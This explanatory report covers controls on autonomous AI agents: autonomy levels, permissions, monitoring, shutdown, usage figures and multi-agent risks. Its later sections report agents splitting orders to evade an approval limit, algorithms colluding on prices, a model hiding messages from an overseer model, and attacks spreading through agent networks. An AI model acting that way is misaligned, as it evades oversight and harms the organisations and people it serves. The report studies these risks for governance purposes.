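# Controls on autonomous AI agents operating across many sectors

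## What is an autonomous AI agent, and what does controlling one involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools to reach a goal, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do office work. Agents increasingly run in critical infrastructure and defence too, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. Controlling an agent means keeping its actions within limits set by the people responsible for it, noticing when it exceeds them, and being able to stop it.

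Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on what it covers. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the current definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasizes independence from the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, instead applied a working test. To qualify, a system had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input and pursue a broad objective through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded requests across related tasks. The last condition suits a survey of general-purpose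 products better than a theory of control, because an agent that only buys supplies could fail it and still spend money.

### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes text (and often images) as input and produces text as output. The model cannot send an email or pay a bill by itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists what surrounds the model: a harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails under which it operates; tools, such as email or accounting software; and an environment, which determines the files, websites and systems the agent can access. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and feeds the result back as new input. Many agents also have a memory, which stores information from earlier steps or sessions.

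These parts run in a loop. Anthropic's example is an employee who asks its model, Claude, to file the receipts from a business trip.

1. Perceiving: the agent takes in the request and the photographs of the receipts.
2. Planning: it sets out the steps, which are to transcribe each photograph, extract the amount and the vendor, choose an expense category and submit the claim.
3. Acting: it works through the steps and submits the claims to the company's expense system.
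4. Checking: it reads the system's response. The system has flagged a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and nothing in the agent's input states what the cap is.

The agent then asks the employee whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the employee agrees, the policy becomes part of the input, the agent revises its plan and the loop starts again. The loop ends when the task is complete or the agent needs something from a person.

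A chatbot built on the same model could explain the expense policy, but the employee would have to file the claim. Chatbots therefore mostly cause harm when a person acts on their output, as Staufer and colleagues point out, whereas an agent can cause harm directly.

A fixed script can also act, and companies have used scripts to automate expense claims for decades. A programmer writes a script's steps in advance, so a reviewer can read them before anything runs. An agent produces its steps during the task, so before the run the reviewer can inspect only the limits placed on it. In practice, most business deployments are hybrids of fixed rules and some autonomy, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

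Many copies of one agent can run at once. Each copy, called an instance, has its own task, memory and permissions. An instance that another agent starts to do part of its work is called a sub-agent. IMDA distinguishes three common arrangements: agents in sequence, each passing its output to the next; a supervisor that calls on specialists; and a swarm whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Dividing the work lets a company give each agent only the tools for its own part. It also makes the work harder to follow because the user no longer sees a single thread of actions, as Anthropic concedes of its own products.

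### The five autonomy levels

Agents differ greatly in how often they involve a person. The most widely used scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale and places it in a tradition that runs from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels of driving automation. The scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. Feng and colleagues illustrate every level with the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

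- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. It might suggest search terms or summarise a page that the user has opened.
- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent share the plan and the work. The user hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice, for instance on which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
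- Level 4, approver: the agent works alone and turns to the user only when something blocks it or an action needs a signature. It might ask for a password, or for a yes or no to the format of the report.
- Level 5, observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

On this account, autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow task. Autonomy is also separate from reach. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but regularly stops for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy but can affect far less. IMDA uses the term "action-space" for the range of actions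 open to an agent, given its tools and its permissions on them. Both autonomy and action-space matter for control, and a rule that limits one does not limit the other.

A level is therefore only a rough guide to risk. *ARC* holds that higher levels call for more rigorous governance, which is reasonable as a default. But Feng and colleagues describe a case where levels 4 and 5 differ little. An agent that can earn money by itself once a user has clicked "approve" poses risks close to those of an agent that needs no click. Approval also loses value when users stop reading what they approve, and an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues also count as a user any person or AI system that makes the initial request, so another agent may approve a level 4 agent's actions with no human involved.

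Measuring a finished product's level of autonomy is harder than defining the levels. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent attempts a set of tasks first alone, then with approvals, then with advice, until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This makes the level depend on capability again, since a weak agent that never asks for help would fail the first round. Staufer and colleagues' Index applies the levels to products on the market using public documentation, without such testing.

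### An invented example: a hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to buy routine supplies. Every night the agent reads the stock levels in the hospital's inventory system. When surgical gloves run low, it starts several sub-agents, each of which compares prices at a few suppliers, returns a list and shuts down within minutes. The main agent picks an offer, places the order with the supplier's own sales agent and pays from a hospital account. The purchasing manager must approve any order over $5,000.

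This is a level 4 agent. Its action-space covers one database that it can read, the suppliers' price lists, an ordering channel and a payment service. Errors can spread even in a set-up this small. IMDA warns that a single invented stock figure in a supply chain could make orders at later steps far too large or too small.

### Who can see and change what

At least six parties have a hand in the gloves order. Their positions differ roughly as follows.

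| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | The model's training and test results; the agent's inputs and outputs only if it also hosts the model | The model's behaviour and built-in safeguards |
| Agent developer | The software firm that built the purchasing agent | The agent's design, and any logs that customers share | Instructions, available tools, logging and stop functions |
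| Deployer | The hospital | Its own systems, settings and activity logs | Which systems the agent reaches, and the 5,000-dollar limit |
| User | The purchasing manager | Requests for approval and results | The task and each approval |
| Cloud platform | The company whose computers run the agent | Computing use and network connections | Isolation from other systems, and whether the agent runs at all |
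| Counterparty | The supplier, its sales agent and the bank | Only the messages, orders and payments that arrive | Whether to accept, refuse or ask for proof |

One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. More often, different companies hold them. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses build their own agents with OpenAI models. HubSpot cannot foresee every way a business will use its agent, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Safety-testing only the model can then give false assurance, because the agent's behaviour also depends on tools and settings that someone else chose.

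A companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for a single safeguard among different parties. To limit what an agent can access, the agent developer ties permissions to the current task, the deployer decides which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud platform provides an isolated environment for the agent to run in. If one party does its part badly, the others may be unable to tell.

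Whoever runs an AI agent is best placed to monitor it. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary of research from 2024, bases its proposals on companies that run agents for their users, because these companies tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs. That access disappears when users run agents on their own hardware, as they can with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. As partial substitutes, Chan suggests that cloud companies could investigate unusually large uses of computing power, and that banks or other services could require a digital signature from any agent that connects to them. He considers oversight much harder in these conditions, and neither measure would catch a small agent that runs on a private machine and avoids such services.

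### Monitoring, permissions and shutdown

Controls on agents fall into three broad families, which act at different moments.

Permissions apply before an agent acts. They determine what it may read, change or spend, usually under the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its current task needs. Permissions can also be conditional. Anthropic lets users mark each type of action as always allowed, blocked or needing approval, so Claude may read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. The hospital could write "never pay more than 5,000 dollars" into the agent's instructions, or it could set the payment service to reject larger sums. IMDA prefers the second kind of control where possible, because an agent may lose track of an instruction or an attacker may persuade it to ignore one.

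Monitoring happens during and after an action. Software or staff can watch an agent in real time and hold back anything suspicious, and an activity log lets them reconstruct events later. Suppose the purchasing agent places ten orders of 4,900 dollars in one night. Each order is within the limit, so only a monitor that adds them up will show that the agent has spent 49,000 dollars. Chan argues that real-time monitoring works best when the behaviour clearly breaks a rule and someone can respond quickly. Logs are useful for harm that people recognise only much later.

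People use shutdown once something has gone wrong. The Singapore AI Safety Institute uses the wider term interruptibility, meaning that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls that allow this. Reversal is often the difficult part. If the hospital switches off its agent at midnight, the supplier still has the orders the agent placed at eleven. Sub-agents may also keep working unless the shutdown covers them.

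All three families depend on identification, which means knowing which agent acted and for whom. If the purchasing agent logs in with the manager's own password, the records attribute its orders to her. The hospital cannot give the agent narrower access than she has, and cancelling the password locks her out as well. Giving the agent a separate identity removes these problems and lets the supplier check that identity before shipping the goods. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says more generally that identification lets counterparties verify whom they are dealing with, investigators attribute actions afterwards, and operators know where to intervene. Identification is harder for sub-agents, because lasting credentials are impractical for an instance that exists for a few minutes.

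An action logged under a trusted identity can also be improper. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that "identity is every bit as important as privilege", and describe a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted identity. Identification shows under whose authority an action took place, but establishing whether the action was proper requires sound permissions and monitoring.

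Records of what an agent did reveal a lot about the person it worked for, and Chan warns that whoever collects them could use them for surveillance or sell them. Services might also admit only agents from approved companies, leaving people stuck with agents that serve them poorly. He suggests limiting the strictest measures to high-stakes fields such as finance and law, or recording only that an agent used a service, not what they exchanged.

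## How many agents are in use, where, and how independently do they act?

Nobody knows how many AI agents are in use. Published figures range from 30 to nearly two billion, mostly because they count different things. The low figure is the number of selected products, and the high one is the number of sessions that future hardware could run. There is better evidence on narrower questions, such as what kinds of agents companies sell, what one model developer's customers use them for, and how long agents work before a person steps in.

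### What counts as one agent

One language model can power many products, and thousands of customers can each configure the same product differently. Instances and sub-agents further multiply the number of agents. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) describes agents that hand dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents.

The hospital's purchasing agent shows how much the totals differ. Suppose some item runs low on each of 30 nights, and each night the agent starts afresh and uses six sub-agents.

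| Unit | Number over 30 nights | A control that works on this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1, shared with many other companies | Safety testing before release |
| Product | 1, sold to many hospitals | Built-in logging and stop functions |
| Configured agent | 1 | The 5,000-dollar limit on orders |
| Main instance | 30 | Stopping one night's run |
| Sub-agent | 180 | Access to a price list that expires within minutes |

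The hospital could truthfully report one agent or 210 instances. If it counted only the instances running at a given moment, it would report no more than seven.

A rule about "each agent" therefore needs to specify whether it means each configured agent or each instance. The hospital would have one agent to account for under the first definition and seven new ones every night under the second. The choice also determines what a control misses, since stopping Tuesday's instance doesn't prevent Wednesday's from starting.

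### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index counts products. Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates by searching with the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and checked the list against others, including an online directory of more than 600 tools and agents. To be included, a product had to meet the working test for agency, be publicly available and general in purpose, and be usable without software engineering skills. It also had to meet at least one of three criteria for importance: it had reached 10,000 internet searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub if it was open source; its developer was worth at least $1 billion; or its developer belonged to one of several recognised groups of leading AI companies.

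Thirty products met the criteria, which excluded agents that companies keep for internal use, tools that only write code, and specialised products such as legal assistants. The gap between 30 and 600 is therefore weak evidence of the market's size.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products, or 1,350 in all, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and company policies. They did not test how the agents behaved. Each researcher covered the same fields for every product, which made the entries easier to compare. At least one colleague reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries; 23% responded, but the team received substantive comments on only four products.

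Developers released 24 of the 30 products, or gave them major new agent features, in 2024 and 2025. American companies developed 21 and Chinese companies five. The Index sorts the products into 12 chat applications, 13 enterprise platforms for automating business tasks, and five browser agents, a group that also includes agents that operate a phone or desktop directly. Developers advertise 12 products for research, 11 for business workflows such as sales or personnel work, and seven for operating websites and apps, though customers may use them differently.

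Autonomy varies with the type of product.

- Chat assistants tend to work at levels 1 to 3. They carry out one set of actions and wait for the user's next message.
- Browser agents work at levels 4 and 5. Once a user of Browser Use or Perplexity's Comet has sent a request, the user cannot easily intervene until the agent finishes.
- Enterprise agents change level over their lifetime. While an employee is designing one, the employee chooses its triggers and limits, sometimes with AI help at level 1 or 2. After deployment it often runs at levels 3 to 5. On six of the platforms, an incoming email or a change in a database can start an agent with no human involved in the task.

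This last pattern matters for inspections before deployment, because the inspector sees a person making every decision, but the agent may work alone once deployed. Chat products pose a similar problem on a shorter timescale. The same product can operate at level 1 in ordinary conversation and at levels 3 to 5 in a "deep research" mode, so a single grade would be misleading.

The spread of levels in the Index does not represent the spread among all agents in use. Staufer and colleagues included only products capable of at least level 2, and a product with millions of users counts the same as one with a few thousand.

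Developers disclose far less about safety than about features. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 products that the AI Agent Index website identifies as the most autonomous, developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Enterprise platforms had the most gaps, with no public information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products. Instead, they tend to publish data-security certifications, which cover a different risk from the missing safety information.

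Information on usage is also incomplete. Twelve products either give customers no way to monitor usage or only notify them when they reach a limit. For many enterprise agents, public documents do not show whether a customer can follow individual runs. Some deployers may therefore be unable to count their own agents' activity or report it to others.

In the Index, Staufer and colleagues write "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that something was absent, so a company marked "none found" may still test thoroughly in private. Few companies gave substantive replies, so the team had little chance to find out. The team also relied on documents in English and Mandarin, so the Index may understate what developers elsewhere disclose. It is strong evidence of what large developers publish, but much weaker evidence of what they do. Its cutoff was 31 December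 2025, so it predates the surge of interest in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread widely in early 2026.

### Which sectors use agents

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That answer could mean anything from a small trial to a company-wide deployment. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

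Data from model developers are closer to actual use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) made through the company's public API, which customers' software uses to reach its models. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call by sector, risk and human involvement because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data.

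Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. The researchers suggest that software came first partly because people can test code by running it. Checking an agent's work in law or medicine takes far more effort, so adoption there may be slower.

The share of calls is a poor measure of the share of agents because some agents make far more calls than others. A coding agent that edits files 500 times in an afternoon adds 500 calls to the sample, while an agent that makes one payment adds one. The sample therefore overstates software's share of deployments, as Anthropic acknowledges, though by how much is unknown. It also covers only one supplier between late 2025 and early 2026, and other suppliers' customers may differ.

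In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Each project counts once, however many agents work on it.

### How independently agents act in practice

The autonomy levels in the Index describe what products allow. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls gives some idea of how customers use them. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Actions that looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

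The 73% figure could be too high or too low. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it detected no human involvement, but it sometimes detected a human who was not there, so they treat the figure as an upper bound. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic cannot see, and the figure would not count that review.

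Humans were less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is partly because a person can approve three steps more easily than three hundred. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

The researchers also had Claude score calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, a different scale from the five autonomy levels. They grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores. Fetching patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 and 7.7. Planting hidden code to steal access keys had the highest risk score, at 6.0, and scored 8.0 for autonomy, though the researchers believe many of these calls were security tests. They also could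 not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. The scores are useful for comparing activities, but a risk score of 2.2 for automated trading does not establish that it is safe.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding product, Claude Code, and it measured how long turns last there. A "turn" runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may have brought shorter tasks.

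Time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because faster models and sub-agents working in parallel finish the same work sooner. An agent could therefore do more without supervision even as its turns became shorter. Anthropic's records of its own staff avoid part of this problem by counting human interventions, which fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

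Claude Code sometimes limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The researchers note that these figures do not show that it stopped at the right moments.

They conclude that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them, a gap they call a "deployment overhang". Their main evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product could all have contributed. If they are right, agents may become more autonomous just because users change their settings, and a regulator who watches only for new model releases would miss the change.

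Usage data exist only once an agent is in use. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way to assess an agent without running it. An assessor reads the orchestration code, the software that connects the model to its tools and directs the work, and scores it against a list of attributes. This would be cheaper and safer than live tests, but the assessor needs the code. In the Index, 23 of the 30 products are fully closed, so outsiders could currently apply the method to at most seven.

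### How many agents the hardware could run

Some researchers study computer chips instead of usage, because the computing power available for inference (running a trained model) limits how many agents can work at once. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Li estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Li combined chip sales data with an index of how well chips perform inference. Epoch built the index because inference performance can improve much more than a chip's raw speed suggests, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

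Chip makers report even larger gains for particular systems. NVIDIA states that its GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. That figure is the seller's best case. It applies to one model at one required speed, on a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions.

The figure of nearly two billion comes from Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, also for Epoch AI. They projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production. From these they calculated how many chips manufacturers could make, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They estimated that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run.

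Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session. Such a session runs 168 hours a week, the combined hours of 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, so 1.9 billion agents match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. Few real agents run continuously. If the hospital's agent runs for 20 minutes a night, it would take 72 agents like it to match the hours of one of Li and Bye's.

Li and Bye's figures are for capacity, and actual use could be well below it. Data centres may open late, and much of the hardware will do other work, such as training new models. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they conservatively assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. Applying that share to their count of 1.9 billion agents would reduce it to 380 million. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly two billion the upper bound, but the calculation uses a central estimate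 of hardware supply, so more hardware or a model that needs less computing power would raise the number.

Demand is the biggest uncertainty. Even with the 20% assumption, Li and Bye's main estimate implies annual revenues of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion at current prices, but the leading developers are on course for roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye consider a glut of agents possible. By contrast, Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Chatbots also use tokens, so his finding does not settle how much work there will be for agents.

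### What nobody can see

No organisation has a full count of the agents in use, and the companies best placed to produce one have only partial data. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests through its API come from the same agent, so it can count tool calls without knowing how many agents made them. To protect privacy, its published analysis also leaves out activities that only a few customers pursue, which could hide a rare but dangerous use. Websites can count only the visiting agents they recognise, and six of the 30 products in the Index imitate ordinary browser traffic. A register of agents could fill some of these gaps, but only for agents whose operators enter them.

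Use inside companies is even harder to observe, but the little published evidence suggests rapid growth. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices an outside customer would pay, so the total could rise because of more agents, longer runs or more expensive models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's research was done by AI at one point in time and how well staff oversaw its agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. Ordinary companies that build agents for their own use publish nothing comparable.

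The number of agents running on open-weight models on private machines is also unknown, and these agents may not be much weaker than those developers can observe. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

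## Why are many agents harder to control than one?

A control that works well for one agent can fail for a million, even if each is just as reliable. More agents take more actions, so errors that are rare for one agent become common overall. They work in more varied settings, so fewer rules suit them all. They also increasingly interact with one another, which causes failures that an agent working alone cannot have.

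### Number

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of being a serious error. On average, the agent would make one serious error every 5,000 days, or about 14 years, and most companies would replace it before seeing one. A million such agents would take 200 million actions a day, and about 200 of those would be serious errors.

Each task is as safe as before, and the extra errors come with extra useful work, but controlling the agents is now a different job. A company can thoroughly investigate one error every 14 years. With 200 errors a day, someone has to find them among 200 million actions and continuously repair the damage. Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms at that volume.

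Errors this rare are also hard to measure before release. By a standard statistical rule, testers who see no errors in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need 3 million actions without a serious error. One agent would take 41 years to perform that many, while 3,000 copies could do it in five days. Even then, the result would hold only for tasks like those in the test.

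Aviation has a standard suited to very large numbers. The American regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). If the agent in the example runs around the clock, it makes a serious error every 120,000 hours, which is about 8,000 times the aviation target. The comparison is rough, since many serious errors are not catastrophic. Even at the aviation rate, a million agents running continuously would together make one catastrophic error about every six weeks.

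Better models do not automatically bring agents closer to such a standard. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures gives each task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores. If two agents each succeed in half of all runs, one that always succeeds on the same half of the tasks gets 1, while one that succeeds or fails at random on every task gets 0. A deployer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it may fail on any task.

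Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would look good on average, but it would cause 10,000 catastrophes over a million tasks.

### Variety

The same action can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Deleting all files older than 30 days frees space on a software company's test server, but in a hospital it could destroy patients' records. If the hospital's purchasing agent replaces an unavailable brand of gloves with a cheaper one, it probably saves money, but if the new gloves contain latex, they could harm a surgeon who is allergic to it. A safeguard that only checks whether the agent may substitute products cannot distinguish a safe substitution from a dangerous one.

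A single rule for all settings is therefore likely to be too strict for some or too loose for others. If it were strict enough for an operating theatre, it would make an office agent nearly useless, but relaxing it to suit the office would make it unsafe for surgery. The variety of settings also makes testing harder. If agents can take 20 kinds of action in 50 kinds of workplace, there are 1,000 combinations to check, and each new kind of action adds another 50.

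A general test can miss problems that matter in a particular setting, as a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes illustrates. The institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks from areas such as customer service and office work, and checked both their results and how they handled sensitive data. Agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled the data, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, so they would have passed a test that checked only task success.

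Good results in one setting may also not carry over to another. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in validation but far worse in hospitals. It only made predictions, so a doctor could ignore a bad one. An agent acting on the same prediction might not give the doctor that chance.

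More central testing would only partly help, because much of the relevant knowledge is local. For example, the hospital knows about the surgeon's allergy, but the agent developer doesn't. However, few hospitals can run the thousands of trials that a developer can.

### Reach

Agents also affect one another. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, a thousand form 499,500, and a million form almost 500 billion, which is too many for anyone to test in advance.

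The way designers connect agents can matter more than the number of agents, because most of those pairs will never communicate. The hospital's main agent and its six sub-agents form 21 possible pairs, but each sub-agent communicates only with the main agent, so six pairs are in use.

The number of connections is likely to grow, though, because shared standards make it easier for agents from different companies to work together. The Model Context Protocol, for example, connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent connects them to each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the likely result as a new economic layer in which agents trade with each other. Designers could separate this layer from the human economy, at least for testing in high-risk sectors. Otherwise, agents would take part in the existing economy.

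According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), replacing people with agents can make a network larger, because software is easy to copy; faster, because agents send and act on messages quickly; and denser, because general-purpose agents can deal with many kinds of partner. Each change gives people less time to notice a problem before it spreads.

Errors can build up along a chain of agents even when nobody intends harm. Hammond and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 news articles eight times, each time in a different style, and checked how many factual questions about the original a reader model could still answer. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%. A loss of roughly 6% per rewrite might go unnoticed in a test of a single step. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so newer models may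 lose less at each step.

Deliberate attacks can spread faster because one agent can pass them to many others. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which a single malicious image compromised a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, it would reach a million in 20 steps.

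### Correlated failure

Many agents are easiest to manage when they fail independently, but agents that share a model, tool or supplier may fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each deploy an agent that has a 1% chance of failing in any week. On average, ten agents fail per week whether or not they share a cause. Independent failures would be spread fairly evenly across weeks, whereas a fault shared by every agent could make all 1,000 fail in the same week.

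| Cause of failure | Average per week | Typical week | Bad week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each deployment | 10 | Between 3 and 18 fail | More than 20 fail, about once in 13 years |
| Half the risk is shared | About 10 | About 5 fail | All 1,000 fail, about once in four years |
| Entirely shared | 10 | None fails | All 1,000 fail, about once in two years |

A repair team that can handle 20 failures a week would nearly always cope if the failures were independent. If the fault were fully shared, the same team would have nothing to do for most of two years and then face 1,000 failures at once. Someone who looked only at the average, or at a few quiet months, would probably judge the system with the shared fault to be at least as safe as the one with independent failures.

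Shared faults also weaken backups. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a bank that uses five agents to detect fraud, all adapted from one base model. Suppose each agent misses one fraud in ten. If they fail independently, all five will miss the same fraud only once in 100,000 cases. If they share a blind spot, all five will miss one in ten, as a single agent would. Because all five agree, the system will also report high confidence that those fraudulent payments are legitimate.

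Organisations normally use one base model for their agents because varied agents cost more to build and are harder to maintain. Buying from several developers reduces the risk but may not remove it, because different models often have similar designs and overlapping training data. Hammond and colleagues add that few organisations can afford to train the most capable models. They recommend using more varied models, introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike.

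Sharing a model has advantages too. One correction can repair a shared fault in all 1,000 deployments, whereas separate faults would each need their own repair. Agents derived from the same model may also predict each other's behaviour more easily. A deployer would want similar agents for work that needs close coordination, and different ones where one agent checks another.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

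Some failures arise from how agents interact, even when every agent works as designed. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Driving on the left or the right is safe as long as everyone on the road chooses the same side. In one experiment, researchers trained one model to follow American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles, which require moving right, and another to follow Indian rules, which the researchers set as moving left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while two models without this training failed in only two. Each trained model had learned a workable rule, so testing each one separately under its own country's rules could have missed the problem.

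Ordinary words can cause the same trouble. In an invented example from *Risk Analysis Techniques*, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

Agents with different goals are in conflict when they reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even with the best models, the resource survived in only 54% of runs. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

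A conflict between agents can also defeat an approval requirement. *Risk Analysis Techniques* describes a hypothetical retailer with one agent that tries to keep shelves full and another that tries to limit the money tied up in stock. The second agent requires the finance chief's approval for any order over $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents do well on their own targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and ends up with too much of some products and too little of others.

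Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually at the expense of someone outside the group. After petrol stations in Germany began using price-setting algorithms in 2017, their margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents, which suggests that collusion requires neither advanced AI nor an instruction to collude.

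More capable agents may be better at hiding their communication. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model hid messages for another in ordinary text while an equally capable overseer model watched. GPT-4's messages went undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The rate rose when the sender and receiver had background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

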